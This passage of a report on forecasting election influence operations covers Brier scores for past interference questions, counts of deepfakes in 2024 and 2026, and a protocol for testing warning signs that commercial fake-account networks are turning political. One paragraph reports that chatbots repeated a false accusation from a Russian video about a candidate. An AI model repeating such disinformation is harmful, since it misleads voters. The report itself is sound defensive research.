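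Published reports may also become scarcer. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described weakening cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners ahead of the 2026 midterms. Researchers also depend heavily on a few companies. *Old Meets New in Online Influence*, by Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, rated Meta's threat reports among the strongest attributions in the field. But Meta often does not disclose its removals of financially motivated networks, which are the most likely to turn to political influence unnoticed.

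A question that relies on one company is especially likely to miss influence attempts. In June 2023 Metaculus, another public forecasting site, asked whether Meta would claim that there had been AI-driven coordinated inauthentic behaviour aimed at the 2024 US presidential election. Forecasters put the chance at 66%, and the answer was no. That was correct for Meta, but OpenAI had reported an Iranian operation that used its models to write articles and comments about that election (Straight Arrow News, 2024).

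The switching question avoids this problem because monitors settle it from their own records, but it covers only networks already on the list.

### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from what happened, so lower scores are better. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A 66% forecast scores 0.34 × 0.34, or 0.12, if the event occurs and 0.66 × 0.66, or 0.44, if it does not. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

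Forecasting sites have hosted few questions about election interference by networks of fake accounts. The table gives scores for five resolved questions on related subjects. Besides the one about Meta, Metaculus hosted AdamK's question (2018) on whether the midterms would be hacked, one about deepfakes of candidates in the same elections, and one about politicians blaming a deepfake for their defeat.

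| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta claims AI-driven coordinated behaviour aimed at the 2024 US election | 66% | No | 0.44 |
| The 2018 US midterms are hacked | 45% | No | 0.20 |
| A deepfake of a 2018 US candidate gets two million views | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| A 2023 Meta report indicates that a language model may have been used in an influence operation | 16% | No | 0.03 |
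| A politician in a G20 country blames a deepfake for losing a major election before 2025 | 1% | No | below 0.01 |

The average score is 0.14. None of the five events happened, so answering 0% every time would have scored a perfect zero. Forecasters gave every event some chance of happening, but five questions are too few to conclude that they exaggerate the danger. One forecast from the same site, still open for 2025 and 2026, gave a 4% chance that a court would block the certification of a statewide result because of foreign interference.

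The score is hard to use when events are rare. In the example with 10,000 networks, a forecaster who gives every network the base rate of 2% scores 0.0196. One who uses the deletion sign, giving 11% to flagged networks and 1.4% to the rest, scores 0.0191. The sign is informative, but it improves the score by less than 3%. Monitors should therefore report the score together with its improvement over the base rate and the number of converters they caught.

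### Expectations and counts for 2024

Early in 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation, amplified by AI, the world's most severe short-term risk. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* quotes that warning and compares it with WIRED magazine's list of AI uses in that year's elections. In 39 of the 78 cases there was no deceptive intent. For the other 39, the essay estimates that someone without AI could have made similar content for no more than a few hundred dollars.

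The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, also found less AI-generated falsehood in the 2024 elections than people had feared. Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 that there was no conclusive evidence that such content had meaningfully affected any result. It was scarce compared with ordinary false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who saw it mostly agreed with it already. The institute counted 16 viral cases in the British general election and 11 in the French and European elections combined, according to the European Centre for Counterterrorism and Intelligence Studies. In the US campaign it found "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate" volumes, as quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

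Counts like these depend heavily on what their compilers collect. An international panel of scientists found 215 deepfake incidents across 50 countries with competitive national elections in 2024, according to CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*. But Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, gathered 231 around the US election alone. The Knight essay acknowledges that the WIRED list might be missing many entries.

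Forecasters correctly predicted that operators would use AI, but there is no evidence that it has swung elections. Microsoft identified a Chinese operation in Taiwan's January 2024 election as its first confirmed case of a state using AI-generated material to influence a foreign vote, according to *AI-pocalypse Now* (Carr and Köhler, 2024). Dawn reported that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, called the gap between what people had expected and what appeared "quite significant". But Clegg could speak only about what Meta had caught, and in October 2024 the Atlantic Council thought there were "almost certainly yet undiscovered operations" using AI.

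These reviews looked at pieces of content, most of them fake pictures, videos and recordings. None counted commercial networks that turned political, so they give no base rate for how often this happens.

### Expectations and findings for 2026

Several analysts warned against treating 2024 as a guide. Linzer and Harper (2025) wrote in *Countdown to the Midterms* that the absence of catastrophe should not be mistaken for stability. A month before the vote, a headline in The Fulcrum (2026) called AI disinformation potentially one of the biggest threats to the midterms. Nobody can score that claim, because almost any outcome is compatible with "could be one of the biggest".

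Stockwell's *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (2025) was more specific, describing attempts to reduce turnout and feed false information to chatbots in the 2025 elections. Both dangers appeared in the 2026 midterms. Russia's Matryoshka network circulated fake celebrity videos that urged people not to vote. The morning after Storm-1516's video about James Talarico appeared, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated its false accusation to users, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. It is unclear whether the Russian operators deliberately targeted the chatbots.

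The episode also weakens the Knight essay's case against alarm, which was that AI makes falsehoods easier to produce but not easier to distribute, because a chatbot that repeats a falsehood is distributing it.

Two other findings came out in October 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project identified 220 AI-generated political advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026). Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that Iranian operatives tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories by seven imaginary reporters in news outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published them. The advertisements are not fake personas, and the imaginary reporters had not been used commercially before.

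A month after the 2026 midterms, nobody appears to have published a review comparable to those of 2024. A forecasting question about attribution in 2026, with the same one-year window, would still be open, and nothing published so far would resolve it as "yes".

### Testing the system

Monitors should first freeze the indicators by recording the thresholds, the definition of the event and the expected ratios in a dated file and giving it to the independent reviewer. If they later improve the list, they should give the new version its own start date and keep running the old one alongside it. Otherwise they could adjust a threshold after each surprise and end up with a list that fits past events perfectly but may not predict new ones.

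The next step is to test the warning signs on past cases. By October 2020, Twitter had published 35 datasets covering 83,481 state-linked accounts and 16 countries. The datasets lack old profiles, and Elmas and colleagues could find only 46% of the accounts in the Internet Archive's sample, so testers could check fewer than half for renaming. They would also have to pick out the accounts with a commercial past, which may leave only a few dozen networks. If 10 of 30 networks that turned political showed a sign, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 51%.

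The harmless networks should be chosen just as carefully. A random sample would not work, because Elmas and colleagues found that most randomly chosen renamed accounts had barely changed and were trivial to classify. Better comparisons are commercial networks of similar size and age that changed hands, switched languages or created accounts in batches, but kept selling things. Someone outside the test should cut off each network's records at a fixed date and mix the two groups together, so that the analysts do not know which networks later turned to political influence.

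The testers must then correct for the share of converters in their test. In a test with equal numbers of converters and harmless networks, 86% of the alarms from the deletion sign would be right. If only 2% of networks were converters, 11% would be right. The precision of Elmas and colleagues' first software fell from 94% on state-linked accounts to 82% on popular ones, a milder form of the same problem.

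The real test is to apply the frozen list to the elections of 2027 and 2028. The monitors choose the elections in advance, including some where they expect nothing, and record a probability a year, six months and one month before each vote. They should include regional elections, since Stockwell thinks fewer fact-checkers watch them and their voters may be easier to persuade. They also need to save copies of the accounts throughout.

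The forecasts should have to beat two simple methods. The first assigns every network the same probability, the base rate. The second predicts that whoever interfered last time will do so again. It would have worked well for Storm-1516, which had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, in 2024. If the indicators cannot beat the second method, investigators would do better to focus on known operators.

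If a platform removes a flagged network before it converts, nobody can know whether the alarm was right. The monitors should record such networks as removed, not as false alarms, and judge the indicators mainly on networks at the Watch level, where nobody intervenes. If 595 of those networks showed the deletion sign and only about 12 converted, the rate would be the 2% expected by chance, and the monitors should drop the sign.
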